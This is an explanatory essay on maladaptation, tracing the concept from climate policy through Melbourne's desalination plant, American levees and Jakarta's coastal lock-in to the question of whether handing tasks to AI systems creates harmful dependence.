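# Maladaptation in climate policy and in adjustments to AI that deepen dependence

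## What maladaptation means and how the question reaches AI

In climate policy, maladaptation is an action meant to reduce vulnerability to climate change that instead increases it or shifts it onto other people, now or later. A seawall is the usual example. Because it keeps out ordinary floods, people build behind it, and a flood high enough to come over the top then does more damage than it would have done on empty land. The term entered the climate literature in the early 1990s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, now counts avoiding maladaptation as part of responding effectively to climate change.

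Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. More AI is an obvious remedy for some of the problems that AI creates. For example, software can sort job applications that other software wrote, or find security holes before an attacker's software does. Each such step is a delegation, in which people hand a task or decision to an AI system. Delegations can protect people well, but they can also leave a dependence, a condition in which losing the system would cause serious harm because nobody has kept up an adequate fallback (the people, skills and procedures that could take over). Whether a given delegation is comparable to the seawall depends on details, and climate researchers have argued for some thirty years about which details matter.

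### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in one flood

A town of a few thousand people on a low estuary faces a hazard: a storm surge could come up the river. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (Pörtner, Roberts et al., 2022) defines a hazard as a physical event or trend that may cause death, injury or damage. Exposure is the presence of people and things they value where the hazard can strike, such as the town's low streets, school and electricity substation. Vulnerability is how easily those people and things are harmed. A bungalow whose elderly tenant has no car is more vulnerable than the three-storey house next door, although the two are equally exposed. The IPCC's definition of vulnerability also includes a lack of adaptive capacity, which is the ability of people and institutions to adjust to harm or change.

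The town can lower its risk in two ways. Mitigation reduces the hazard by cutting the emissions that raise the sea, and it needs the rest of the world to join in. Adaptation prepares the town for the surge with a wall, raised floors, a siren, or a new school uphill. Pörtner and colleagues' account of climate risk also includes the risk introduced by human responses to climate change, which they describe as a new addition to the concept.

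### How the definition widened

The IPCC's 2001 report defined maladaptation narrowly, as "an adaptation that does not succeed in reducing vulnerability but increases it instead" (quoted in Barnett and O'Neill's *Maladaptation*, 2010). This definition is based on outcome and does not specify whose vulnerability matters. The IPCC's next full assessment did not define the term.

Barnett and O'Neill define maladaptation more fully, as action that people take "ostensibly" to avoid or reduce vulnerability to climate change, but that harms other systems, sectors or social groups or makes them more vulnerable. This definition adds a purpose, since people must present the action as protection. It also adds harm to others, so a wall that protects one district by pushing water into the next now qualifies. They also describe five kinds of maladaptation, all judged against the alternatives that were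 available. Read literally, though, the definition leaves out the plainest case, a wall that ends up endangering the people behind it, because it counts only harm to "other" groups.

The 2022 wording closes that gap and broadens the concept considerably. Pörtner and colleagues apply the word to actions that *may* lead to a higher risk of bad climate-related outcomes, whether through higher emissions, increased or shifted vulnerability, more unequal outcomes or lower welfare, now or in the future. They add that maladaptation is mostly unintended. A risk of harm is now enough, and the harm need not be vulnerability. But almost any expensive public work lowers somebody's welfare a little, so the 2022 definition also covers many projects that nobody would compare to the seawall. The older core of the concept, vulnerability that rises or shifts as a result of an attempt to reduce it, is the part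 that applies easily to other fields.

In the same IPCC summary, Pörtner and colleagues report, with high confidence, more evidence of maladaptation across many sectors and regions than at the previous assessment. They trace much of it to actions that address one sector or risk in isolation and aim at short-term gains. Such actions can produce lock-in, where an earlier choice becomes very hard to reverse. They give the example of seawalls, which work in the short term but can increase exposure in the long term unless they are part of a longer adaptive plan. Maladaptation tends to harm marginalised groups most.

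Maladaptation differs from adaptation that merely fails. Suppose the town buys a siren and nobody can hear it over the wind. The money is gone, and the residents are about as safe as before. Barnett and O'Neill treat such cases separately, as actions that simply did not work. Now suppose the residents had trusted the siren and stopped posting somebody to watch the river. The siren fails in the same way, but this time it is maladaptation, because giving up the watch has left the residents worse off than if they had never had a siren.

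The label is also easy to misapply. Barnett and O'Neill cite Agrawal and Perrin's warning that outsiders often class herders' migration during drought as maladaptive, when detailed studies show it is a rational and long-practised way of keeping a livelihood.

### Degrees of maladaptation

Most responses do some good and some harm, so a yes-or-no label fits them poorly. *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation* (Reckien, Magnan and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats successful adaptation and maladaptation as the two ends of one scale. It argues that few responses are inherently good or bad. A response's position on the scale depends on local conditions, who is judging and when, and it can shift as conditions change or slow consequences appear.

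Reckien and colleagues rate a response on six criteria. Three concern whole systems, and ask how the response affects ecosystems and greenhouse gas emissions, and whether it helps bring about systemic change or only deals with a single risk. The other three concern fairness, and ask how it affects low-income groups, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. Drawing on 2,032 screened articles, they scored case studies from 1 (harmful) through 2 (neutral) to 4 (strongly beneficial), and averaged the results for 24 types of adaptation. The overall mean was 2.3, slightly above neutral. Changes in diet and food waste scored highest, at 3.2. Insurance scored 1.4, and coastal infrastructure, which includes seawalls, scored lowest, at 1.0.

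A value of 1.0 is the bottom of the scale, yet Reckien and colleagues also write that no option sits at either end point, and they mention coastal projects in low-income communities that did better. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so 1.0 is probably best read as "very near the bottom".

Hard coastal defences scored lowest because they usually cause emissions, damage ecosystems by changing how sediment moves, and protect wealthy places first. On the coast of Colombia, 1,484 hard structures, mostly protecting tourist sites, led to substantial erosion. Walls also score at the negative end for systemic change because they are meant to keep things as they are. None of the six criteria directly measures whether the people behind the wall, as a whole, stand to lose more in a later flood, so the low score is only weak evidence for the mechanism that makes the seawall the standard example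 of maladaptation. Reckien and colleagues accept that users might add criteria, such as increased risk from other hazards or for neighbouring communities. They also acknowledge that they weighted the six criteria equally, left missing values out of the averages, and lost local context in the averaging.

The idea of a scale is worth keeping for AI, since delegating a task to AI can protect people and weaken them at the same time. The scores themselves do not transfer, because nobody has a comparable body of case studies on AI and half of the criteria would need replacing.

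### Adaptation to AI

The distinction between mitigation and adaptation reached AI governance mainly through Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They call their counterpart to mitigation "capability-modifying intervention". It means influencing which AI capabilities developers build and who gets access to them, for instance by training a model to refuse harmful requests or by releasing it in stages. Adaptation, as they define it, means reducing the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. A footnote draws the climate parallel explicitly. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's plain-language version, illustrates the parallel with flood defences and changes of crop. It also uses the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks to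 seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

Their case for adaptation starts from cost. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As a given capability gets cheaper, more people can build it, and a policy that relies on controlling developers has to cover ever smaller ones. Users can also often remove a model's safeguards or talk their way round them. And restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. For example, keeping virology out of a model to hinder bioterrorists also makes it less useful to medical students.

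Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps: the development of a capability, its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three. One of their examples is spear phishing, fraudulent email that a criminal tailors to a particular victim. A company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details out of reach (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such messages and restrict who may open sensitive files (defence). It can also leave false documents on its servers, so that stolen files are less useful to anyone who buys them (remedy).

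None of that requires AI, but Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that governments encourage companies to build and share AI systems for defence, above all in cybersecurity, where a leading model might find and patch flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. In the same paper, they examine a different danger, the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. The harm begins with ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, as institutions rely more on AI because it looks more efficient. The AI systems then produce work and audit trails that people alone can hardly supervise, so institutions come to rely on AI auditors too.

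Delegation is a defence near the end of the chain in the cybersecurity example, but in the loss-of-control example it is the use that leads to the harm. The two examples are consistent, because a program that patches software is very different from one that sits on a company board, and for high-stakes decisions Bernardi and colleagues propose limits on automation and requirements for human oversight. However, they do not say how to tell when delegation used as a defence has started to contribute to a loss of control. They give only general advice to monitor each adaptation once it is in place and then expand, change or drop it.

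### Resilience work in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly used the term resilience, which Bernardi and colleagues define as the capacity to adapt. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) offers indicators that a government or company could use to try to measure it, covering a society's vulnerability, its ability to cope just after a shock, and its longer-term adaptive capacity. The delegation problem appears in the indicators for cyber risk, where reliance on digital services counts towards vulnerability and AI-driven threat prediction counts towards adaptive capacity. A country that came to rely on AI-driven threat prediction might reasonably appear under both headings. In a trial on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues avoided an overall score, partly because nobody has defined adequate resilience.

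Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, apply the same framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, and try it on Microsoft's public documents. They come closer to the problem when they argue that a company adds to society's vulnerability through the reach of its products, because customers' dependence on a technology becomes a background condition for later failures. They also raise the objection that talk of resilience can make a technology look inevitable and shift responsibility to the people downstream, who then have to adjust. Climate policy has the same dispute over whether adaptation reduces the pressure to cut emissions.

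Using AI for defence has meanwhile become standard advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes among its goals for resilience shifting the balance between attack and defence towards safety, often with AI systems that specialise in defence. Funding is following, and Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Dependence on AI is not one of these four areas, though research on how AI affects young people's learning could be relevant.

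The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, finds little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. It also warns that well-meant AI research for resilience may make risks worse, because a tool that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Such research would backfire by strengthening the hazard, whereas the seawall backfires by creating dependence, which weakens the people it was supposed to protect.

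The closest match in recent AI writing comes from moral philosophy. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), on AI systems that behave in human-like ways, borrows the concept of "pathogenic" vulnerability, which arises from or is worsened by responses meant to reduce harm. This is very close to the IPCC's 2001 definition of maladaptation, though it was reached separately. AI writing does not seem to discuss maladaptation by name at any length. Applying the term to AI is therefore an inference from the literatures on climate and AI resilience, and neither has tested it.

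### Why people delegate, and what to ask when they do

The climate concept of maladaptation covers only some cases of handing work to AI, because people do it for different reasons. Many do it because the system is cheaper, faster or better. Others do it to keep up with competitors or colleagues who use AI. Some do it to protect themselves from problems AI has created, such as automated attacks or a mass of machine-written text.

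In the strict sense, only actions taken for protection count as adaptation to AI risk. This restriction comes from Barnett and O'Neill's wording, under which an action must at least be presented as reducing vulnerability. The IPCC's looser definition of adaptation includes taking advantage of opportunities, so it could also cover actions taken for gain. But then every profitable use of AI would be an adaptation, and every regrettable one a maladaptation.

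It is hard to say whether a firm that automates to keep up with its rivals is adapting to AI. The firm is protecting itself from a loss that AI helps cause. But it resembles a farmer who deepens a well because the neighbours have deepened theirs. The farmer is responding to the neighbours rather than to the drought, and leaves them with less water in turn. Motives can also be mixed, and an organisation that buys an AI system to save money may well say it did so for security.

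Whether a choice counts as maladaptation depends on its motive, not on how bad the result is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a human-led route to a society vulnerable to losing control of AI, in which people seeking economic and strategic benefit make choices such as giving an advanced system wide permissions in a high-stakes setting. Choices made for gain are not maladaptation, but they could still end in disaster. The same holds for what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps.

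Four questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular case, whether the response is a wall or a piece of software.

1. What was the response protecting against? If nobody can name a hazard, the motive was probably gain or keeping up, and the case falls outside the strict concept however badly it turns out. For AI cases the hazard also has to come from AI. A hospital that automates to cope with a shortage of doctors is adapting to the shortage.

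2. What protection did it give? Seawalls do keep water out, and an account of maladaptation that leaves out the benefit is only half an account. A response that protected nobody and harmed nobody is a plain failure, like the siren that no one could hear.

3. Whose vulnerability rose, compared with which alternative? It may be that of the people who adopted the response, of their neighbours, or of whoever comes later. The comparison matters just as much. A security team that leans on AI may be less able to work unaided than it was ten years ago and still be far safer than a team that now faces automated attacks without it. The fair comparison is with what people could actually have done instead, which might be a simpler tool, the same tool with regular practice at working without it, or limits on the dangerous capability at its source.

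4. Can people undo it? Here the answer turns on the fallback: whether anyone still knows how to do the work, how long it would take to train others, and what would go wrong in the meantime. First impressions are a poor guide. In an essay on life with AI that Imagining the Digital Future published, one contributor argues that early adaptations quietly narrow later options even when they look practical and reversible at the time. A contract that allows cancellation at a month's notice settles little if the staff who used to do the job left two years ago.

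## Melbourne's desalination plant and the five kinds of maladaptation

Barnett and O'Neill based their account of maladaptation on Melbourne's water supply, and later events have provided an unusually good test of their verdict. When they wrote in October 2009, the city had had below-average rain every year since late 1996. Storages fell to about 25% of capacity in that drought, according to the *2026/27 Desalinated Water Order Advice* (2026) from Melbourne Water, the public wholesaler that runs the city's reservoirs. In June 2007 the Premier of Victoria, the state around Melbourne, announced two projects in response. A desalination plant on the coast near Wonthaggi would produce up to 150 gigalitres (GL, or billion litres) of drinking water a year from seawater. The Sugarloaf pipeline would bring another 75 GL a year from an irrigation district in the north. Together they would cost at least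 A$4.25 billion, which Melbourne Water planned to recover by raising water prices about 11% a year from 2009 to 2013.

In *Maladaptation*, Barnett and O'Neill name five ways an adaptation can do more harm than the alternatives. They conclude that Melbourne's two projects did harm in all five.

The best-known kind is an increase in greenhouse gas emissions, which adds to warming and so to the need for further responses. Desalination uses a lot of electricity. Barnett and O'Neill cite estimates of over a million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent from the plant itself and more than 900,000 tonnes for each year of operation. Supporters answered that new renewable generation would match the plant's demand. But that new capacity equalled 70–90% of existing renewable capacity, and without the plant it could have been used to cut existing emissions.

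An adaptation can also burden the most vulnerable disproportionately. The plant was to occupy thirteen sites that matter to the Bunurong Aboriginal community, who vehemently opposed it. Higher water prices also hurt poor households more, because they spend a larger share of their income on water and have fewer ways to cut their use, especially if they rent.

An adaptation has a high opportunity cost if a cheaper or less harmful option would have done the job. Barnett and O'Neill's main alternative is to treat wastewater to the highest standard and pump it into the reservoirs. By their estimate, this would have supplied about 320 GL a year, 42% more than the plant and pipeline combined, at 60% of the cost. Rainwater tanks on houses with large roofs would also have been cheaper. But the wastewater figures are based on a 2003 government paper, and Victoria never built the scheme, so its actual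 cost is unknown. The Wonthaggi plant ran months late and far over budget, as Eco-Business' *Desal water runs but no drinking for years* reported, and a recycling scheme might have done the same.

The fourth kind of maladaptation weakens incentives to adapt. During the drought, many Melburnians had bought rainwater tanks, reused their washing water, taken shorter showers and planted natives that tolerate dry spells. Cheap measures such as rebates and public education had encouraged them. Barnett and O'Neill predicted that the two projects would undo this progress by shifting responsibility back to the government, and "stifle the water conservation norm".

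The last kind is path dependency. Large engineering works commit money and institutions to a course that is hard to change later, even if the climate or the economy turns out differently from the forecast.

### What happened after 2010

The drought broke before the plant was ready. AquaSure, the consortium contracted to build and operate the plant, finished it in December 2012, five and a half years after the announcement. By then dams were filling and a new state government was in office. The government ordered no water for the plant's first year and, as Eco-Business' *State's first desal order* reported, had already mothballed the pipeline.

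The plant stood idle for more than four years. The government placed its first order, for 50 GL, in March 2016, and the water began to reach Cardinia Reservoir a year later, according to Sustainability Matters' *Desalinated water starts flowing in Victoria* (2017). The journalist Burrows noted at the time that politicians had first promoted the plant as an "insurance policy" and that the water minister now meant to switch it on every year. But the government ordered nothing for 2023–24, and the plant stayed in "long term preservation", according to Melbourne Water's *Desalination data*. The government again ordered nothing for 2024–25 because the reservoirs were healthy after three wet years.

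Then the rain failed again, and storages fell from 90% to 73% of capacity between October 2024 and September 2025, the biggest annual drop since the earlier drought. The government ordered 50 GL of desalinated water for 2025–26 and the full 150 GL for 2026–27, and deliveries of the larger order began a month early, in June 2026. Storages rose by 106 GL over that winter, to 69.3%, and more than a third of the increase was desalinated water. Even so, in an update in Eco News' *Melbourne's Annual Water Outlook* (2026), the city's water corporations warned that restrictions remained possible.

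By January 2026 the plant had delivered 505 GL since its first order, roughly a quarter of what it could have made since 2012. Its emissions were therefore probably far lower than Barnett and O'Neill feared, even before any offsets. According to the Premier of Victoria, the state had bought renewable energy certificates to cover the plant's power and sold those left over while the plant was idle to pay for the first two orders.

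### What customers pay, and whether they still save water

Customers pay a great deal for the plant whether or not it runs. *Melbourne Water Final Decision* (2026), by the state's price regulator, the Essential Services Commission, allows $510.9 million in 2026–27, and $2.43 billion over five years, for "security payments" to the plant's operator. These payments keep the plant available, and the water costs extra. Melbourne Water will add several hundred million dollars more to its asset base and recover that amount from customers over a longer period. The 2026–27 payment alone works out to a crude average of a little over $210 for each of the 2.4 million water customers, including businesses.

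The water itself adds less to bills. The 125 GL order for 2019–20 added about $10 to a household's bill, according to SBS's *Households pay for Vic desalination order*, and the 50 GL order for 2025–26 added about $12. The full order for 2026–27 is part of an average rise of $73 for owner-occupiers, which the Essential Services Commission attributes mainly to inflation. When the plant was new and producing no water, Government Career's *Melbourne water bills set to soar* reported a larger expected rise of $200 in one year, and the regulator's chairman called the plant the largest single cause.

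Barnett and O'Neill were therefore right about at least the direction of the effect on poorer households. Renters are affected too, because two of Melbourne's three water retailers are recovering the cost of the 2026–27 order through usage charges, which tenants pay.

Their prediction about household saving looks weaker. Residential use rose about 6%, from 160 litres per person per day in 2014–15 to 169 litres in 2024–25. It then fell to about 159 litres in the year to September 2026, although the plant was running for about half of that time. Governments also kept asking people to save water. The minister relaunched a campaign for 155 litres a day at the same time as the first water order, according to Yarra Valley Water's *Securing Melbourne's water supply* (2016), and the target is now 150. These figures do not suggest that the norm of saving water collapsed, though they cannot show what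 people would have used without the plant, and dry weather makes people more careful anyway.

Total demand on the system rose by 17% between 2014–15 and 2024–25, from 433 to 509 GL a year. Melbourne Water attributes the rise to population growth and to supplying more water to other towns. There is no sign that the plant caused either, for example by making Melbourne's water seem secure enough to attract people, as a seawall attracts people to the land behind it. The region has still come to depend on the plant. In May 2026 the water minister, Harriet Shing, told the state parliament's Public Accounts and Estimates Committee's *Inquiry into the 2026–27 Budget Estimates* (2026) that the region would need another 95 GL a year by 2030 even with the plant at full capacity.

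The plant creates path dependency mainly through its payments. Each year the government can choose among seven order sizes from zero to 150 GL, so the water supply is quite flexible, but the payments are not. Eco-Business put their likely total at up to $24 billion over 28 years, without adjusting for inflation. Melbourne can still turn to other sources of water, and a task force is due to advise on them in March 2027, but customers will be paying for Wonthaggi whichever it recommends.

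### Waste or insurance

At the same hearing Shing recalled that critics had "howled down" the plant as unnecessary, and said that without it Melbourne and nearby Geelong would already be under water restrictions. That is plausible, but subtracting all the water Shing credited to the plant from current storage overstates its effect. The 505 GL equals 27.9% of the system's storage capacity, and subtracting that from the 64% in storage that month would leave 36%, well inside the zone that Melbourne Water treats as critical. However, the reservoirs were nearly full at the start of 2024. Without the earlier desalinated water, they would have had more room for rain in the preceding wet years, so the real gap would have been smaller. The contribution of the 50 GL that arrived in the second half of 2025 is easier to estimate, and Melbourne Water puts it at 2.7% of storage.

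Shing also compared the plant with having no new supply, whereas Barnett and O'Neill compared it with recycled wastewater, which a city keeps producing in a drought. So a dry 2026 shows that Melbourne needed more water than its catchments supplied, but not that seawater was the right source.

Insurance in general is hard to judge for this reason. Whether a family's house burns down doesn't settle whether its policy was worth the price. A fair test considers what buyers could have known at the time about how likely the loss was, how bad it would be, what the cover cost and what else was on offer. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant is needed in one year out of ten and costs $511 million every year. On average, it pays for itself only if it prevents about $5 billion of harm in each year it is needed. A city that badly wants to avoid running out of water might reasonably pay more than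 that calculation suggests, but that doesn't justify passing over a cheaper policy.

Nobody in 2007 could have known when the drought would end, which counts in the plant's favour, but the plant was never likely to open in time to rescue Melbourne from the drought that prompted it. Storages can lose 16–24% of their capacity in a severe drought year, and from March 2008 they averaged less than 30% full. Two more years of such losses would have nearly emptied the reservoirs long before the plant opened. The plant therefore makes sense only as cover against the next drought.

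Barnett and O'Neill do not consider the alternative of building the same plant later. Storages were down to 49.6% in May 2019. If the government had waited until then and built at the same pace, the plant would have been ready in late 2024, as the steep fall began. The government would have saved years of payments for an idle plant, but gone without several hundred gigalitres of water and relied on the wet years to refill the dams. Waiting would have been an obvious gamble in 2007.

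Melbourne Water's yearly advice shows how to judge insurance in advance. For 2026–27, its analysts tested each possible order of desalinated water against 112 sequences of river flow, adjusted to the drier climate since 1997, and let later orders respond to conditions. Storages were below 75% in November 2027 in 64% of the sequences with no order in 2026–27, and in 27% with a full order. The full order raised the average cost of producing water over three years from $181 million to $239 million. If it rains, a full order can also mean losing river water that the reservoirs could otherwise have caught, at least 62 GL in the first year in the worst tenth of cases. The calculation rightly leaves out the security payments, because Melbourne owes them whatever it orders. For the same reason, a sensible order in 2026 is little evidence about whether building the plant in 2007 was sensible.

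Barnett and O'Neill's own example of a wasted plant has dated in a similar way. Santa Barbara, in California, built a US$34 million desalination plant in 1990 but, by their account, never used it because rain was ample. The city called the plant an insurance policy, but Barnett and O'Neill thought it was more likely kept because of the money already spent on it. After another long drought, Santa Barbara rebuilt the plant and has used its water since 2017. The plant is now a weaker example of pure waste, although keeping it on standby for decades still cost money and a new plant might have served as well as the overhauled one.

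Neither plant is easy to classify as a "success" or a "maladaptation". Tubi and Williams's *Beyond binary outcomes in climate adaptation* (2020) uses large-scale desalination to argue that analysts should apply both concepts to the same project and trace where and when its good and bad effects fall. At Wonthaggi, these effects fell on different people at different times. The Bunurong had the plant on their land from the start, and households paid for it while it sat idle for four years after 2012. The clearest benefit has gone to people living in Melbourne when the dry years returned.

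## Levees and seawalls that draw people into danger

Unlike Melbourne's desalination plant, flood defences often draw people towards the hazard. A levee is an embankment, usually of earth, that keeps a river or the sea off low ground. The levee effect is the growth of building behind a flood defence, which makes the rare flood that overtops it more damaging. This effect is why the seawall is the usual example of maladaptation.

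A levee can draw people into danger because it stops most floods. Suppose a river used to flood some low fields about once in twenty years, and a new levee holds back everything short of a flood with a 1-in-200 chance of occurring each year. Before the levee, a family on that land had about a 21% chance of paying off a thirty-year mortgage without a flood. Behind the levee, the chance is 86%. The land now seems safe, and in most people's experience it is. Developers build houses there, the newcomers have no memory of high water, and some let their flood insurance lapse or never buy any. When a flood does overtop the levee, it damages a suburb instead of pasture.

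People can reasonably buy land behind a levee, because it really is safer and each buyer adds only a little to the eventual damage. Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019), in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management*, call this levee effect well documented and write that it often makes problems worse, especially when levees fail. Whether it cancels the benefit of a levee depends on how much extra building there is.

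### How much building cancels the benefit

Suppose a floodplain holds $100 million in assets, has a 1 in 20 chance of flooding each year, and loses everything in a flood. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood to 1 in 200. If the assets behind it then triple, the expected loss still falls to $1.5 million a year, but a flood that overtops the levee destroys $300 million instead of $100 million. The levee reduces the expected loss as long as the assets grow less than tenfold, though any growth makes the flood that overtops it costlier.

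A national government with hundreds of levees can reasonably plan around average losses, because the levees won't all fail at once. A single town can't spread its losses that way, so one $300 million flood might ruin it where several smaller floods would not.

Engineers have long chosen dike heights by weighing building costs against expected flood damage. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) describes van Dantzig's 1956 model, in which the expected damage is the chance of a flood times the discounted value of the goods behind the dike. The best height minimises the total of damage and building costs. The model assumes that the value of the goods does not depend on the dike's height, so it leaves out the levee effect. It also assumes that the sea rises and the land sinks at constant rates.

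The break-even point of 10 favors the levee, mainly because the calculation assumes that every flood destroys everything. An ordinary flood may only wet the ground floors. Suppose the floods that the levee stops would have destroyed a tenth of the assets, while those that overtop it destroy them all. The expected loss without the levee is then $0.95 million a year, and the levee no longer reduces expected losses once g reaches 1.9. The original break-even point also depends on the levee keeping its standard of protection, and falls from 10 to 2.5 if sinking land or bigger floods reduce that standard to 1 in 50 years.

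The levee's effect on risk also depends on what would have happened without it. If the town would have tripled in size anyway, the levee did not cause that growth and simply protects a larger town. If the levee drew houses that would otherwise have been built on a dry hill, it added their whole flood risk to the total, but it added much less if they would have been built on another floodplain. The total also leaves out what people gain from living by the river, which is presumably why they moved there.

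### Building and insurance behind American levees

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from the United States. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combines records of thousands of levee systems with about seventy years of annual land-use maps. Some counties grew faster after a levee was built and others grew more slowly, so the researchers aligned all the levees by construction year and compared the average speed of urban expansion before and after. Expansion accelerated by 62% in the protected floodplains and by 29% in the surrounding counties.

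The county figure is a rough guide to how fast floodplains would have grown without levees. By that standard, floodplains with new levees expanded about 26% faster than they otherwise would have (1.62 divided by 1.29). The 26% applies to growth rather than total area, so it implies a fairly small g. If the built-up area would have doubled over some decades without levees, it would have grown to 2.26 times its old size with them, which makes g about 1.13. That is well below even the stricter break-even point of 1.9. However, built-up area is not the same as value, and the effect was stronger than average in the central and western states. Counties are also an imperfect comparison, since officials may put levees where they already expect growth.

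Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, studied housing and found a larger effect. They compared the change in places that got a levee with the change over the same period in places that did not (a difference-in-differences design). New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%, and in a separate analysis the effect shrank with time but was still present decades later. Even on land that started out empty, a 50% higher rate of building would give a g of only about 1.5. Georgic and Klaiber accordingly conclude that extra development may partially offset the benefit of further levees.

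The average American levee has probably reduced expected losses, while making the worst floods worse. It has also changed who pays for flood damage. In the draft paper *Levees*, Vinnakota and Ziff (2023) studied how household flood insurance changed when 165 levees were built. They compared places that had just got a levee only with places that would get one at least four years later, because places that never get a levee may differ in wealth and flood risk. Over the three years after construction, the share of homes with flood insurance fell by 1.6 percentage points from a base of 8%, a drop of 20%. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half its size.

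Levees can also make insurance cheaper, which would make the result harder to interpret, but only after the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) accredits them, and most American levees aren't accredited. Vinnakota and Ziff therefore read the early fall in insurance as a response to the levee itself. Some of the fall may be sensible, since a household paying the same premium to insure against a smaller risk gets less for its money. But Vinnakota and Ziff also cite evidence that homeowners systematically misunderstand the risk that remains. Dropping insurance leaves a household less able to recover from a flood, and in that sense more vulnerable.

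### Regulation and the reversal after the 1970s

Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect on building weakened over time and reversed after the late 1970s, so that building in leveed floodplains no longer outpaced building in the surrounding counties. They suggest that regulation and legislation may have caused this.

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, and FEMA took it over about a decade later. The programme maps land with at least a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year, and owners there must buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. Local governments can adopt and enforce ordinances on floodplain building. Buyers who might once have judged the land by how dry it looked can now see the risk on a map, and they often have to pay an insurance premium.

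The timing alone doesn't show that regulation caused the reversal, though. By the late 1970s, developers may already have built on much of the best land behind levees, or officials may have been building more levees around existing towns, where there was less room to expand. Either could produce the same reversal on its own.

*A Nationwide Analysis of Community‐Level Floodplain Development Outcomes and Key Influences* (2024), by Agopian, Hino and colleagues, makes the regulatory explanation more believable. The study covered 18,548 American communities between 2001 and 2019. For each one, the researchers divided the floodplain's share of new development by its share of the buildable land. A town with 30% of its buildable land in the floodplain and 15% of its new development there scores 0.5. Only 26% of communities scored above 1, meaning they built in the floodplain more than chance would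 predict. Most communities were steering growth away from floodplains, although developers still built 844,000 homes in them over those years.

This is good evidence that American communities can restrain floodplain building, but weaker evidence about levees, because Agopian and colleagues define the floodplain by FEMA's high-risk zones, and accreditation moves land behind a levee out of those zones. New housing behind an accredited levee would usually not count as floodplain development.

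Accrediting a levee lowers insurance premiums and relaxes the requirement to insure, although a flood can still overtop the levee. Vinnakota and Ziff found no clear further change in insurance after accreditation, possibly because the effects of the lower price and the looser requirement offset each other. The levees in their construction sample date on average from 1995, well after the reversal in building. American regulation may therefore have stopped levees from attracting extra houses while households behind new levees continued to drop their insurance. If Ding and colleagues are right about what caused the reversal, the harm came from levees combined with loose rules about the land behind them, and governments elsewhere could tighten those rules without removing their levees.

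### Jakarta and coastal lock-in

Rules of this kind only work if a government can keep to them when people want to build. The economist Allan Hsiao has studied why that is hard in Jakarta, where the government has proposed a seawall. Balboni and Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise*, put the urban area's population at 32 million and expect 35% of the area to be below sea level by 2050. Developers take more risk because they expect the government to pay for defences, a problem known as moral hazard.

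Hsiao's model adds up welfare over time. In simplified form, welfare in each period is W = r − c − e, where r is the value residents get from their housing, c is what developers spend on building and e is what the government spends on defence. Defence is worth more when it protects more buildings. Because buildings last, what developers build in one period affects what the government will want to defend in the next.

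Publicly funded flood defences can make it profitable to build in the wrong place, as an invented example shows. A block of flats would be worth 120 on the coast and 100 inland, and would cost 80 to build in either place. Defending the coastal site would cost another 30, so the inland block has the higher net value, 20 against 10. But the developer expects the government to pay for the defence, which makes the profit 40 on the coast and 20 inland, and so builds on the coast. Once the flats are standing, the government does pay, because spending 30 is better than losing flats worth 120.

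The government might announce that it won't defend new buildings on the coast, but developers have little reason to believe this, because they can foresee that it will want to defend them once they are built. Balboni and Hsiao describe the same pressure acting at several levels. Coastal residents can force a local government to defend them, and the local government can force the national one to do the same. Today's government can also commit its successors to defending whatever it allows people to build, and they cannot go back and regulate it. The result is coastal lock-in, with too much building by the sea and too little inland. In principle the government could bind itself or restrict building, but Balboni and Hsiao note that neither is easy.

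Hsiao (2023), in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta*, finds that moral hazard causes severe lock-in and limits migration inland even over the long run, and that incentives to develop inland reduce the problem. In the invented example, such an incentive could be a government payment of 25 to anyone who builds the block inland. The developer's profit there would rise to 45, compared with 40 on the coast. The payment costs less than the 30 for defence, and it would work without a threat to let homes flood. In practice, some of the money would go to people who would have built inland anyway, and the people already living on Jakarta's low ground would still need protection.

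The strength of the effect is uncertain because these results come from a model and Jakarta has no completed seawall to check them against. Balboni and Hsiao report that expected government defence can account for Jakarta's property prices while flood risk alone cannot. But buyers who underestimate flood risk might also pay high prices near the sea. In a later abstract in *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation*, Hsiao (2024) describes the main result more mildly, as a delay in moving inland.

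Some of the people who stay by the sea will not have chosen to. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Inequality* (Hsiao 2024) uses a related model and finds that sea level rise will double inequality in flood exposure in Jakarta. Richer residents can move to higher ground, where they bid up prices and push poorer people out.

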